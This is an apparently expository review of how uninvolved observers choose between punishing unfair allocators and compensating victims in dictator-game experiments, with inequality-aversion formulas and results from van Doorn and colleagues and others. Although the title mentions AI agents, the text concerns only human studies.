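# Helping the victim or punishing the violator: how third parties respond to unfair divisions, in people and in AI agents

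## The observer's choice: background

Mark has $100 to divide between himself and Rick. He keeps $80 and gives Rick $20, and Rick has no say in it. A third person watches, holding $50 that Mark's decision does not affect. This observer can spend some of the $50 to help Rick, spend some of it to punish Mark, or keep it all. Van Doorn, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2018), in *An exploration of third parties’ preference for compensation over punishment*, presented this case, with small variations, to 308 online workers in the United States. In their version, each dollar the observer spent on help added $3 to Rick's total, and each dollar spent on punishment took $3 from Mark's.

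Researchers call Mark the allocator, Rick the recipient and the onlooker the observer, or third party. Much of the interest in observers comes from their possible role in enforcing social norms, the informal standards of behaviour people hold one another to. If only victims reacted to violations, few norms would have any force, because many violations hurt nobody in particular. *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) gives the example of a citizen who doesn't vote. This harms nobody directly, so any penalty has to come from people who lost nothing by it.

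An observer's reaction is also easier to interpret than a victim's. A victim who punishes the violator may simply want revenge, but an observer like the one watching Mark and Rick has nothing to avenge. *Do humans really punish altruistically* points out that revenge could also explain the results of earlier experiments on group contributions, in which the people who paid to punish free-riders had themselves lost out through the free-riding.

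### The dictator game and the third-party punishment game

Mark and Rick are playing what economists call a dictator game. The allocator (the "dictator") receives a sum and chooses how much to give the recipient, who cannot refuse it. In the older ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, so an allocator may offer half for fear of rejection. A dictator doesn't face that risk, so a purely selfish one would give nothing. But across many dictator game experiments, allocators give around 20% of the sum on average.

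Fehr and Fischbacher created the third-party punishment game by adding an observer to a game between an allocator and a recipient. Each group in their Zurich experiment consisted of three students who never learned who the others were. The allocator started with 100 points, the recipient with none and the observer with 50. The allocator could transfer 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points to the recipient. The observer could then assign "deduction points" to the allocator, and each one took 1 point from the observer and 3 from the allocator. The instructions never used the word "punish". The recipient made no decisions and only reported what he or she expected the other two to do. Each student played only once, and the experimenters exchanged the points for Swiss francs at the end.

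Before learning what the allocator had done, observers wrote down how much they would deduct at every possible transfer. The allocator's actual choice then determined which answer counted. This procedure, which economists call the strategy method, produces data even on transfers that allocators rarely choose. But Fehr and Fischbacher conceded that it may dull emotion, because observers are responding to an imagined transfer rather than one they have seen.

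Almost two-thirds of the observers punished the allocator, which a selfish observer would never do, because deduction points cost money and bring nothing back. Roughly 60% punished at each transfer below an even split. When the allocator gave nothing, observers spent 14 points on average, which cut the allocator's income by 42. For each 10 points that the transfer fell short of an even split, average spending rose by 2.8 points and the allocator lost another 8.4. Punishment was close to zero at an even split.

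These figures come from 22 observers, so the percentages are rough. However, *When resources run short*, an experiment from 2026, found the same general pattern. Punishment was virtually absent at a 50:50 split and rose with every step from 60:40 to 90:10. This happened in both the economic scarcity and control conditions, though observers spent somewhat less under scarcity.

Punishment on this scale may not protect anyone. In Fehr and Fischbacher's game, an allocator who kept 10 more points lost an average of 8.4 to punishment, so unfairness was still slightly profitable. An allocator who gave nothing could expect to finish with 58 points, against about 50 for one who split evenly. The average transfer was 24.5 points, close to what allocators give when nobody can punish them. Carpenter and Matthews point out this weakness in *Norm Enforcement* and, like Fehr and Fischbacher, note that it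 could be an artefact of having only one observer. A second observer who punished just as heavily would raise the average loss to 16.8 points for every 10 kept, making unfairness unprofitable.

Victims punish more heavily than observers do. In another experiment, Fehr and Fischbacher let recipients punish their own allocator in one condition and an allocator from a different group in the other. For every 10 points that an allocator gave below an even split, recipients spent about 4.5 points punishing their own allocator and about 2.1 punishing the other group's. Each point spent took three from the allocator, so only punishment by victims took away more than the allocator gained by being unfair.

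Observers in the paper also watched a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by refusing to cooperate, although both do better if both cooperate. Of 24 observers, 11 punished a player who had refused to cooperate with a cooperative partner, but only 5 punished when both players had refused. This suggests that observers considered whether refusing violated a norm, not just whether a player had refused.

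### What a single option hides

These results show that uninvolved people will pay to respond to unfairness, but not what they want from the response, because Fehr and Fischbacher's observers could only keep their money or spend it on punishment.

Suppose three people watch Mark keep $80 and give Rick $20. The first thinks Mark deserves to lose money. The second cares only that Rick has too little. The third dislikes the $60 gap and does not mind whether Mark loses money or Rick gains it. Each can either pay to punish Mark or do nothing. The first will pay, and so will the third, since taking money from Mark is the only way to narrow the gap. The second will probably keep the money, because neither option helps Rick. The experimenter records two punishers and one person who seems not to care. The experimenter cannot tell from the number of punishers or the amount they spend which motive led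 them to punish, and the data do not show that the second person wanted to help.

Giving observers punishment as their only way to respond was enough to answer Fehr and Fischbacher's question, which was whether unaffected people would pay to enforce a norm. It was not enough to support the wider inference that people are punitive by nature. Van Doorn and colleagues argue that punishment came to look like the dominant reaction to unfairness partly because experimenters so often offered no other response. In *Third-party responses to injustice*, a review of work in psychology, criminology and law, Van Doorn and Brouwers (2018) likewise conclude that the focus on punishment led researchers to neglect the victim.

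The neglect is a little odd, given how the research began. *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) tested whether people would pay to reward fair treatment of someone else as well as to punish unfair treatment. Each of 161 psychology students at Cornell University first divided $20 with an anonymous classmate, choosing either $10 each or $18 for themselves and $2 for the classmate. The classmate could not refuse. This was the first dictator game in economics, and 122 students (76%) split the money evenly.

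The part that concerns observers came next. Each student faced two others from the class, one who had split evenly (call her E) and one who had taken $18 (call him U), and had to choose between two allocations:

| Choice | Student choosing | E, who split evenly | U, who took $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with E | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| Share with U | $6 | $0 | $6 |

Sharing with E cost a dollar, and 74% of the students chose to do it. The rate was 88% among those who had themselves split evenly and 31% among those who had taken the $18. In a smaller follow-up, the experimenters paid every participant according to their choice, and 26 of 32 gave up the dollar.

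By giving up the dollar, a student gave E $5 and denied U $6, and could not do one without the other. A student who wanted only to reward E would have ticked the same box as one who wanted only to see U go without. The result is therefore evidence of a willingness to pay for reward and punishment together. Kahneman and colleagues, who were interested in whether customers would punish unfair firms, read it as clear evidence of a willingness to punish, which goes somewhat further than the design supports.

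In 2002, Turillo and colleagues studied reward and punishment separately and, by van Doorn and colleagues' account, found that people sacrifice more readily to reward someone who has been fair than to punish someone who has been greedy. That was an early hint that third parties do more than punish. It was not direct evidence about helping victims, because the person rewarded is an allocator who behaved well and, unlike Rick, has no loss to recover.

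Some years later, Lotz and colleagues (2011) and Leliveld and colleagues (2012) ran versions of the three-player game in which the observer could raise the recipient's payoff as well as lower the allocator's. When observers have both options and choose to act, they mostly favour compensating the recipient, though not in every group or design.

### Who pays and who gains

People often use "compensation" loosely, and specifying whose money is transferred clears up much of the confusion. Three responses need separate names.

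| Response | Who pays for it | Effect on the allocator | Effect on the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The observer | Loses money | None |
| Compensation | The observer | None | Gains money |
| Restitution | The allocator | Loses money | Gains money |

Punishment in this sense destroys value, because the money Mark loses does not go to Rick and the observer is poorer as well. Compensation leaves Mark with all of his $80. Many people probably picture restitution when they hear that a victim should "get the money back". If Mark handed Rick $30, each would have $50 and the observer would have spent nothing. None of the games described so far offers restitution. An observer who would most like to see Mark repay Rick can only pay for half of that outcome, either Mark's loss or Rick's gain.

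Van Doorn and Brouwers define victim compensation more broadly, as any action that aims to repair the victim's harm, including emotional support and mending broken goods, although the studies they review mostly concern money. Compensation with money has a close counterpart outside the laboratory, since many countries run funds that pay victims of crime when the offender cannot. Taxpayers finance both these funds and punishment, even though they had no part in the crime. This is some reason to think that a game in which the observer pays for either response is less artificial than it looks.

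### Desert, deterrence and repair

The table shows how each response affects people's money, but not why anyone should choose it. For punishment, that question has two quite different answers.

On the retributive view, punishment is what the wrongdoer deserves. Kant, its best-known defender, held that retribution is the only moral justification for punishment. Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues (2013), in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound*, state the view in a form that is easy to test. On their version, it is right to punish wrongdoers even if the punishment brings no future benefit. On the deterrence view, punishment is worthwhile if it makes later violations less likely, by making potential violators expect to lose more than they gain. A person who believes only in deterrence has no reason to punish Mark if nobody, including Mark, will ever learn of it.

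*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* separated retribution from deterrence by varying whether punished players would find out about their punishment. One player entrusted money to another, who sent back 0%, 25% or 50% of it, and an observer could pay to punish the second player. That player would learn of the punishment in the open condition but not in the hidden one. Observers punished stingy returns more often than fair ones even in the hidden condition, where punishment could not teach the player anything, which points to retribution. The evidence on how much they spent there was weaker (p = .052, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Open punishment was more frequent and heavier than hidden punishment, as one would expect if deterrence mattered to observers too. Both motives therefore seem to be present, at least in this experiment, and counting punishers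 does not distinguish between them.

The third-party punishment game combines deterrence and desert. Allocators knew beforehand that an observer could punish them, so the threat might have deterred them. But the players met only once and anonymously, so there was no later round in which an observer's deduction could improve behavior. An observer who punished anyway may have thought the allocator deserved it, or may have been following a habit that makes sense in ordinary life, where people meet again.

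Restorative responses start from the harm, and "restorative" too has two meanings. In the narrow sense, a response is restorative if it makes up the victim's loss, as when Rick gets the $30 he was short of an even split. In the wide sense, which advocates of restorative justice usually intend, the money is only part of it. Van Doorn and Brouwers take their definition from Zehr, who describes a process in which the people with a stake in an offence come together, as far as possible, to work out what harm it did, what the people affected now need, and who owes what to whom. Relations between the parties also need mending, and the offender's place among the others may too.

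The economic games test only the narrow sense. Mark and Rick do not talk, so Mark cannot apologise or explain himself, and Rick cannot say what he would accept. Compensation by an observer even fits poorly with the wide sense, because Rick gets his money from a stranger while Mark, who owes him something, keeps his $80.

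## What each response does to the payoffs

Suppose the observer spends $10 of the $50, and each dollar spent either adds $3 to Rick's payoff or takes $3 from Mark's. If the observer compensates Rick, Rick rises from $20 to $50 and Mark keeps his $80. If the observer punishes Mark, Mark falls to $50 and Rick stays at $20. Either way, the observer finishes with $40 and the gap between Mark and Rick shrinks from $60 to $30, but the three of them have $170 in total after compensation and $110 after punishment.

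| Observer's choice | Mark | Rick | Observer | Gap between Mark and Rick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $80 | $20 | $50 | $60 | $150 |
| Spend $10 on compensation | $80 | $50 | $40 | $30 | $170 |
| Spend $10 on punishment | $50 | $20 | $40 | $30 | $110 |
| Spend $20 on compensation | $80 | $80 | $30 | $0 | $190 |
| Spend $20 on punishment | $20 | $20 | $30 | $0 | $70 |

When the observer compensates Rick, the experimenter adds $2 to every dollar the observer gives. Each dollar of punishment removes $4 from the group, one from the observer and three from Mark. Van Doorn and colleagues mention this loss as a possible reason for preferring compensation, which they describe as more like a transfer. At a ratio of 1:3, the difference is greater because compensation adds money to the group. Compensation is a pure transfer only at 1:1, when Rick gains exactly what the observer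 gives up.

The effectiveness ratio also determines how much the observer must spend to make Mark and Rick equal. At 1:3, the observer can do this for $20, by either compensating Rick or punishing Mark. At 1:1 it would take $60, which is more than the observer has. In Van Doorn and colleagues' fourth experiment, half the participants could punish at 1:3 but compensate only at 1:1. An observer in that condition who gave Rick the entire $50 would still leave him $10 behind Mark, while spending $20 on punishment would close the gap. The researchers expected this difference to make people more likely to punish.

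### A formula for disliking inequality

Whether an observer should prefer one row of the table to another depends on what the observer cares about. The standard way to make this precise comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), published five years before Fehr's experiments with Fischbacher. They assume that people value their own money but lose utility from inequality, and that being behind and being ahead can bother them to different degrees. With three players, the observer's utility is

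U = x − (α/2) × [max(m − x, 0) + max(r − x, 0)] − (β/2) × [max(x − m, 0) + max(x − r, 0)]

where x, m and r are the final payoffs of the observer, Mark and Rick. The first bracket adds up the amounts by which others are ahead of the observer, and α (alpha) is how much the observer minds that. The second bracket adds up the amounts by which others are behind, and β (beta) is how much the observer minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt divide by the number of other players, here two, so that inequality does not count for more simply because the group is larger.

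The two weights are easiest to understand with only two players, because the weights aren't divided then. Someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a β of 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away to be less far ahead. Fehr and Schmidt find this very implausible and require β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by $1.25, and Fehr and Schmidt think some people are like this.

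They also assume that β is never greater than α, so that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. Their main support is a study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), who asked people to rank outcomes for themselves and a comparison person. People strongly disliked being behind, and many also disliked being ahead, but less. This restriction on β determines the choice between punishment and compensation.

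### The value of the first dollar

Fehr and Schmidt did not make the following calculation, which applies their formula to Mark, Rick and the observer. At the start, the observer is $30 behind Mark and $30 ahead of Rick. Spending a dollar on punishment leaves the observer with $49 and Mark with $77, so the observer is $28 behind Mark and $29 ahead of Rick. Spending a dollar on compensation leaves the observer with $49 and Rick with $23, so the observer is $31 behind Mark and $26 ahead of Rick.

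| First dollar spent on | Observer's money | Distance behind Mark | Lead over Rick | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | −$1 | −$2 | −$1 | −1 + α + β/2 |
| Compensation | −$1 | +$1 | −$4 | −1 − α/2 + 2β |

Punishment mostly helps an observer who hates being behind Mark. Compensation mostly helps one who is uncomfortable being ahead of Rick, but it leaves the observer slightly further behind Mark. Subtracting the value of punishment from the value of compensation gives 1.5 × (β − α), so compensation is better only if β is greater than α, which the usual restriction rules out.

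If each dollar of punishment takes p dollars from Mark and each dollar of compensation gives c dollars to Rick, compensation is better by (cβ − pα)/2. When the two responses have the same ratio, whether 1:1 or 1:3, compensation is better only if β exceeds α. In van Doorn and colleagues' fourth experiment, where p is 3 and c is 1, β would have to be more than three times α.

These results hold only while Mark has more than the observer and the observer has more than Rick. At 1:3, that covers the first $15 of punishment, which leaves the observer and Mark with $35 each, and the first $7.50 of compensation, which leaves the observer and Rick with $42.50 each. Spending more makes the outcome worse under the formula, because further punishment puts the observer ahead of Mark and further compensation puts the observer behind Rick.

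An observer may also prefer to keep the money, so a response has to be worth more than zero as well as more than the other response. Someone with an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.6 is much more troubled by Rick's poverty than by Mark's wealth. This person compensates, because the first dollar of compensation is worth 0.1 to them and the first dollar of punishment is worth −0.5. At a ratio of 1:1, nobody who fits Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions responds. Punishing Mark costs the observer as much as it costs him, so the distance between them stays at $30, and the only gain is a slightly smaller lead over Rick. Compensation is worth −1 − α/2 + β, which is also negative for any β below 1.

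### Four kinds of observer

Fehr and Schmidt also proposed how common different values of α and β might be, working mostly from the ultimatum game. In that game, the lowest share a recipient will accept shows how much that person minds being behind. Someone who insists on a third of the money, for example, has an α of 1, and someone who insists on four-ninths has an α of 4. Fehr and Schmidt chose values of β to fit the offers people make.

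Their percentages for α and β come separately, but because β can't exceed α there is only one way to combine them. The combinations give four types of observer, whose first dollar at 1:3 has these values:

| Share of people | α | β | Punishment | Compensation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Keep |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −0.75 | Keep |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Punish |
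| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | +3.3 | −1.8 | Punish |

So 60% should keep their money, 40% should punish Mark and nobody should help Rick.

This prediction works reasonably well for experiments that offer only punishment. In Fehr and Fischbacher's game, the formula predicts that the same 40% will punish any transfer below an even split, stopping once the allocator's payoff has fallen to their own. Average spending across all observers would then be 10 points when the allocator gives nothing, and 2 points for each 10 that a transfer falls short of an even split. The actual figures were 14 and 2.8, and about 60% punished. The formula predicts too little punishment but gets the pattern right, and a close match shouldn't be expected with so few observers and rough guesses for α and β.

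Observers who can either punish the violator or compensate the victim mostly compensate when they act at all. This contradicts the formula, under which adding the option to compensate should change nothing because none of the four types wants to compensate.

One response is to drop the restriction on β. The restriction is an assumption about people, so researchers can test it against data. *Inequality signals in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex inform social preference models*, for instance, fits the formula to behaviour and brain activity both with and without Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions. But dropping the restriction would explain compensation only if everyone who compensates minds being ahead of Rick more than they mind being behind Mark. Some people may well feel that way, though it would be surprising if most of those who act did, given how strongly people in other games object to being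 behind.

### The gap between Mark and Rick

A bigger problem is that the formula compares the observer with Mark and with Rick, but never Mark with Rick. Fehr and Schmidt explicitly assume, for simplicity, that players do not care about inequality among the others for its own sake. This assumption makes no difference when only two people bargain, but when there is an observer, it leaves out what made the situation unfair, which is that Mark has $80 and Rick has $20.

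The last two rows of the first table show how odd this is. Spending $20 on compensation makes Mark and Rick equal at $80 each and leaves the observer with $30. The formula counts two gaps of $50, both to the observer's disadvantage, and no benefit from the equality between Mark and Rick. By this formula, an observer who compensates should never spend more than $7.50. Those who chose compensation in van Doorn and colleagues' first experiment said they would spend about $18 on average. That is close to the $20 that would make Mark and Rick equal, but individual amounts varied too widely for the average to show how many people were aiming for equality.

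A rival theory by Bolton and Ockenfels leaves out even more. They propose that people care about their own money and about having a nearly equal share of the total. As Fehr and Fischbacher point out, this gives the observer in their game no reason to act, because the observer's 50 points out of 150 are already an equal third. The same is true of the observer watching Mark and Rick. Spending $10 on compensation would reduce that observer's share to about 24%, and spending it on punishment would raise it to about 36%, so either choice would cost money and make the share less equal.

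Varying the observer's endowment directly tests whether people punish only to improve their own position. Suppose the observer starts with $80, as much as Mark keeps. A dollar of punishment now puts the observer $2 ahead of Mark. Its value to the observer falls to −1 − β/2, which is negative for everybody, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts no punishment.

Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2025), in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*, ran this comparison online with small stakes. Allocators had 50 cents and could give the recipient either half or nothing. Observers had either 25 or 50 cents and could spend up to 10 of them on punishment, with each cent spent taking three from the allocator. Observers with 25 cents spent about 2.3 cents on average punishing allocators who gave nothing. Those with 50 cents, who were no poorer than the selfish allocator,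 still spent between 1.6 and 1.9 cents, depending on whether they responded to an actual decision or answered in advance. The difference in spending between the two endowments was not statistically significant (p = .262). People did notice their endowment, since the poorer observers reported more envy.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect of endowment. The fact that the richer observers punished at all is more informative. They had no disadvantage to remove, so they must have been responding to the difference between the allocator's and recipient's payoffs or to the selfish act that produced it.

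### Adding a concern for total payoff

Observers may also like Mark and Rick to have more money. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors*, express this by adding ω(m + r) to the observer's utility, where ω (omega) is the value the observer places on each extra dollar that Mark or Rick has. Economists call this a concern for efficiency. At 1:3, the first dollar of compensation gives Rick $3, which makes it more attractive by 3ω. The first dollar of punishment takes $3 from Mark, which makes it less attractive by the same amount. Compensation is now better whenever ω is greater than (α − β)/4, so β no longer has to exceed α.

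Even a small concern for other people's payoffs can reverse the prediction. The third type in the table, with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, would punish if inequality were the only concern. At an ω of exactly 0.1, punishing, compensating and keeping the money are equally good for this type. At 0.11, which means valuing another person's dollar at 11 cents, compensation is the best choice and punishment the worst. The type with an α of 4 keeps punishing until ω reaches 0.85.

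A concern for efficiency may also explain what happened when van Doorn and colleagues reduced the effectiveness of compensation to 1:1. Fewer people compensated, but the shift was mainly towards keeping the money rather than punishing. The researchers suggest that compensation came to look like a waste, while people still did not want to punish. The formula gives the same result if the third type, who dislikes destroying value, has an ω of 0.3. At 1:3, this person's first dollar of compensation is worth 0.6. At the mismatched prices, compensation and punishment are both worth −0.6, so the person keeps the money.

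This makes efficiency a serious confound in experiments that compare the two responses. Suppose an observer has no interest in fairness (α and β are both zero) but values another person's dollar at more than a third of their own. At 1:3, this observer will give Rick money and never punish Mark. The experimenter would interpret this as a wish to repair an injustice, but the same observer would have given money to Rick after an even split, or to Mark if the menu had allowed it. There may be a fair number of such people, since nearly a quarter of observers in one of van Doorn and colleagues' control conditions paid to "compensate" a recipient who had just received half. Everyone in that case had $50, so there was no inequality to reduce.

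Changing the effectiveness ratio can't remove the confound. To narrow the gap between Mark and Rick by $30, compensation has to raise their combined payoff by $30 and punishment has to lower it by $30, a $60 difference. The ratio only changes how much the observer pays. Restitution avoids the problem because moving $15 from Mark to Rick would also narrow the gap by $30 but leave their combined payoff at $100.

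Wu and colleagues gave 157 students in Beijing a series of divisions and, each time, offered them one response at a fixed price, either punishing the allocator or helping the recipient. Each token spent changed the target's payoff by 1.5 tokens in some decisions and 3 in others. The students' preference for helping over punishing was stronger at the higher ratio, and an online experiment with 1,258 people reproduced the finding. A concern for efficiency would produce this result, because helping creates more and punishing destroys more when the ratio is higher. But a β greater than α would produce it too. If both responses have the same ratio k, the advantage of compensation per dollar is k × [(β − α)/2 + 2ω], which grows with k whenever the bracket is positive, whether because of β − α or ω.

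Their statistical models are more useful for telling the two explanations apart. Wu and colleagues recognise that inequality aversion alone would favour punishment unless people minded being ahead more than being behind, and they allowed for that possibility by not forcing β to stay below α when fitting their models. Adding the others' total payoff still improved the fit, so a dislike of being ahead was evidently not enough to account for the choices. The improvement is an average over many people, though, and some of them may have helped for that reason.

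### Adding a concern for the gap

Wu and colleagues also include the comparison that Fehr and Schmidt left out. They subtract γ × max(m − r, 0) from the observer's utility, where γ (gamma) is how much the observer minds Mark having more than Rick. (Both additions belong to a larger model with seven motives besides self-interest.) At 1:3, a dollar of either response narrows that gap by $3, so each gains 3γ:

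- **Punishment:** −1 + α + β/2 − 3ω + 3γ
- **Compensation:** −1 − α/2 + 2β + 3ω + 3γ

Since γ enters both lines equally, it affects whether the observer acts at all, but not which response is better for the first dollar. With ω at zero, the second type in the table (α = 0.5, β = 0.25) keeps the money until γ passes 0.125, then begins to punish. Concern about the unfairness between Mark and Rick, on its own, produces more punishment rather than more help for Rick. For someone who minds being behind more than being ahead to choose compensation, the formula also needs some concern for total payoff.

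When the two responses have different ratios, γ does affect the choice. At the prices in van Doorn and colleagues' fourth experiment, a dollar spent on punishment gains 3γ and a dollar spent on compensation gains only γ, so an observer who wants to narrow the gap at the lowest cost should punish. The researchers predicted a shift to punishment for roughly this reason. Compensation remained the more common choice, which suggests that few observers were simply trying to narrow the gap at the lowest cost.

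The gap term also affects how much an observer spends. Beyond $7.50 of compensation, the observer has less than both players, and each further dollar is worth −1 − 2.5α + 3ω + 3γ. If α is zero, continuing is worthwhile when ω and γ together exceed a third. If α is 1, they must exceed about 1.17, because the observer also dislikes falling further behind both Rick and Mark. At $20, Rick reaches Mark's $80, and further spending can no longer reduce the gap between them. An observer who cares mainly about the gap will stop there, while one who cares only about total payoff, and enough to have spent that much, has no reason to stop before the money runs out.

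Observers whose utility follows these straight lines should stop spending only where the order of payoffs changes or their money runs out. Wu and colleagues similarly note that, for victims who can punish, a simple trade-off between self-interest and equality implies either no punishment or enough to restore equality completely, yet people often choose something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their straight lines may not be fully realistic. If the last few dollars of a gap bother people less than the first few, an observer could sensibly spend $5 or $12 and leave the rest of the inequality in place.

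## What people choose when they can do either

Fehr and Schmidt's formula, combined with their estimates of how common each type of person is, predicts that 60% of observers will keep their money, 40% will punish Mark and nobody will help Rick. In the first of van Doorn and colleagues' six experiments, 61.4% of observers kept their money after a single $80–$20 split, but 31.4% compensated Rick and only 7.2% punished Mark.

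The other experiments tested whether people still preferred compensation in different situations, mostly ones that gave them better reasons to punish. The six experiments had 1,355 participants in total. University students took part in the second for course credit, and online workers in the United States took part in the rest. Participants imagined having $50, chose one of the responses on offer and then stated how much they would spend on it. Every decision was hypothetical, so nobody gained or lost money through their choices.

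| Experiment | Condition | Compensate | Punish | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (308 people) | One game | 31.4% | 7.2% | 61.4% |
| | First of several games | 37.4% | 5.8% | 56.8% |
| 2 (137 students) | One game | 56.7% | 7.5% | 35.8% |
| | First of 20 games | 52.9% | 14.3% | 32.8% |
| 3 (201 people) | Mark is unfair in every game | 39.0% | 20.0% | 41.0% |
| | Mark is fair in every game | 22.8% | 2.0% | 75.2% |
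| 4 (202 people) | Both responses at 1:3 | 41.6% | 7.9% | 50.5% |
| | Punishment at 1:3, compensation at 1:1 | 27.7% | 10.9% | 61.4% |
| 5 (204 people) | All three options | 37.3% | 3.9% | 58.8% |
| | No option to compensate | – | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| 6 (303 people) | A single observer decides | 38.8% | 8.2% | 53.1% |
| | Two observers, participant decides | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% |
| | Two observers, the other one decides | 39.6% | 10.9% | 49.5% |

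Five of these conditions are nearly identical, with one unfair act by Mark, one observer, and both responses working at 1:3. Together they include 521 people, of whom 281 kept the money (54%), 204 compensated Rick (39%) and 36 punished Mark (7%). Fewer than half of the people acted, and 85% of those who did chose compensation. The students were more willing to act than the online workers, and 57% of the students compensated Rick in the one-game condition.

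Keeping the money was the most common choice in ten of the twelve conditions that offered all three options, and both exceptions come from the student experiment. In four of the ten, the lead over compensation was not statistically significant, so van Doorn and colleagues conclude that neither choice is clearly more popular. It is still surprising that so many people kept the money, since it was imaginary and they would have lost nothing by giving it away. Some may have answered as they would with real money. Van Doorn and colleagues also suggest that people may see intervening as meddling in strangers' business.

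### Giving people reasons to punish

Van Doorn and colleagues expected more people to choose punishment when the unfair division was the first of a series, because punishing Mark might change how he behaved in later games. Punishment did not reliably become more common. The share of participants who chose it fell from 7.2% to 5.8% in the first experiment and rose from 7.5% to 14.3% in the second, and the overall pattern of choices did not differ significantly between conditions in either experiment. This was a rather weak test of deterrence, because participants made only one decision, after the first game, and had to work out for themselves that Mark might learn from a penalty.

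In the third experiment, participants read that Mark had kept $80, $90 and $80 in games with three different people, and then $80 in a fourth game with Daniel. This time 20% punished him, compared with 2% of those who read that he always split evenly. The comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition, because no participants read about Mark being unfair only once. The pooled baseline is a better comparison, although it comes from other experiments. Punishment was nearly three times as common as in that baseline, while compensation was 39% in both. The extra punishers seem to have been mainly people who would otherwise have kept their money.

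These punishers were also unusually severe. They spent $34.32 on average, although $26.67 was enough to take all of Mark's $80, since each dollar spent took three from him. Perhaps they wanted to reach the $250 he had kept in the earlier games, or perhaps they did not calculate how much they needed to spend. With only 20 of them, it is hard to tell.

Changing the price had a smaller effect. When the ratio was only 1:1 for compensation and still 1:3 for punishment, the share of people who compensated fell from 41.6% to 27.7%, and the share who punished rose by only three percentage points. Those who still compensated spent more, an average of $26.78 compared with $17.94. This would have brought Rick to about $47, close to the $50 he should have had from an even split. They may have been aiming for a fair outcome for Rick and willing to pay more to reach it. But the average would also have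 risen if the less generous compensators dropped out when the price rose, even if nobody decided to spend more.

Van Doorn and colleagues also tested whether people wanted Mark punished but preferred not to do it themselves. In the sixth experiment, some participants shared the $50 with a second observer and said what they would like that person to do with it. Only 10.9% wanted the other observer to punish Mark, about the same percentage as when participants made the decision themselves. Reluctance to punish someone personally therefore does not explain why so few people chose punishment.

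### Taking compensation off the menu

In the fifth experiment, half the participants could only punish Mark or keep the money, as in Fehr and Fischbacher's game. Of these, 16 of 102 (15.7%) punished him, compared with 4 of 102 (3.9%) of those who could also compensate the victim. Van Doorn and colleagues tested for a difference across all three choices, which was almost certain to appear because one group could not compensate. But the difference in punishment alone would also rarely occur by chance (p < .01).

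Most people who would have compensated the victim nevertheless did not turn to punishment when they couldn't compensate. Of the 102 people with all three options, 38 compensated Rick. Without that option, 12 more people punished and 26 more kept the money. The comparison is approximate because different people took part in the two conditions, but it suggests that about a third of those who want to help the victim will punish if they cannot help, and the rest will do nothing.

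Chavez and Bicchieri (2013), in *Third-Party Sanctioning and Compensation Behavior*, found that the available options had a similar effect in the ultimatum game. Third parties could add to or deduct from the players' payoffs. They compensated victims of unfair outcomes rather than punishing perpetrators, but were willing to punish when they could not compensate. Thulin (2017), in *Why We Help The Wronged*, includes this among the experiments in which third parties paid to compensate victims.

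Chavez and Bicchieri also varied the social context of the bargaining. This changed whether third parties believed an unequal outcome was fair, but not how they punished, compensated or rewarded the players. If third parties were responding to perceived unfairness, their choices should have changed along with those beliefs. The result fits better with third parties wanting to help whoever ended up with less.

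Some punishment in single-option experiments may be error. *Do humans really punish altruistically* points out that when observers can only punish or do nothing, every mistake counts as punishment. The 2% who punished a consistently fair Mark give a rough idea of how often this happens, although participants in that experiment could also err by compensating instead. Error on that scale would explain only a small part of the 15.7%.

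However, Fehr and Fischbacher offered the same two options, and about 60% of their observers punished unfair transfers. Something other than the missing option must account for the gap between 60% and 15.7%. One obvious difference between the studies is that Fehr and Fischbacher's participants played for real money.

### When observers can do both

Van Doorn and colleagues required participants to choose one response, so the data do not show how many wanted both to help Rick and to punish Mark.

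According to Van Doorn and Brouwers, observers in a study by Lotz and colleagues believed that an allocator had kept all of a €10 sum, and they had €5 of their own to spend on compensating the recipient, punishing the allocator or both. Some 42.6% did both, 32% only compensated, 6.7% only punished and 18.5% did nothing. The abstract of Lotz and colleagues' paper, *Punitive versus compensatory reactions to injustice*, reports that most participants did both, but this is true only of those who intervened (52%). It also reports that participants compensated more than they punished.

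In total, including those who did both, about 75% of the observers gave something to the recipient and 49% took something from the allocator. If Lotz and colleagues had allowed only one response, and everyone who did both had chosen to compensate, the results would have been 75% compensation and 7% punishment. Nearly half the sample was willing to pay to punish, but most of these people would not have been counted as punishers. Van Doorn and colleagues' 7% measures how many people put punishment first, and may similarly leave out people who were willing to punish but preferred to compensate.

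In *Ethics in economic decision-making*, Leliveld (2009) also let some observers do both. Each of the 73 participants had 50 chips and saw an allocator keep 80 out of 100 chips. One group could only compensate, one could only punish, and one could do either or both, always at a 1:3 ratio. The two single-option groups each spent an average of 14.48 chips. The group with both options spent about 18 in total, with 8.68 on compensation and 10.09 on punishment, a difference that was not significant.

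Leliveld found no preference for compensation on average. Only 22 people had both options. Eight spent the same amount on each, eight spent more on punishment and six spent more on compensation. Most people therefore favoured one response, even though the average looks like indifference.

Wu and colleagues also offered observers one response at a time, but they did find a preference for helping. Their samples were much larger than Leliveld's, so their results are probably the better guide to what people do on average when only one response is available.

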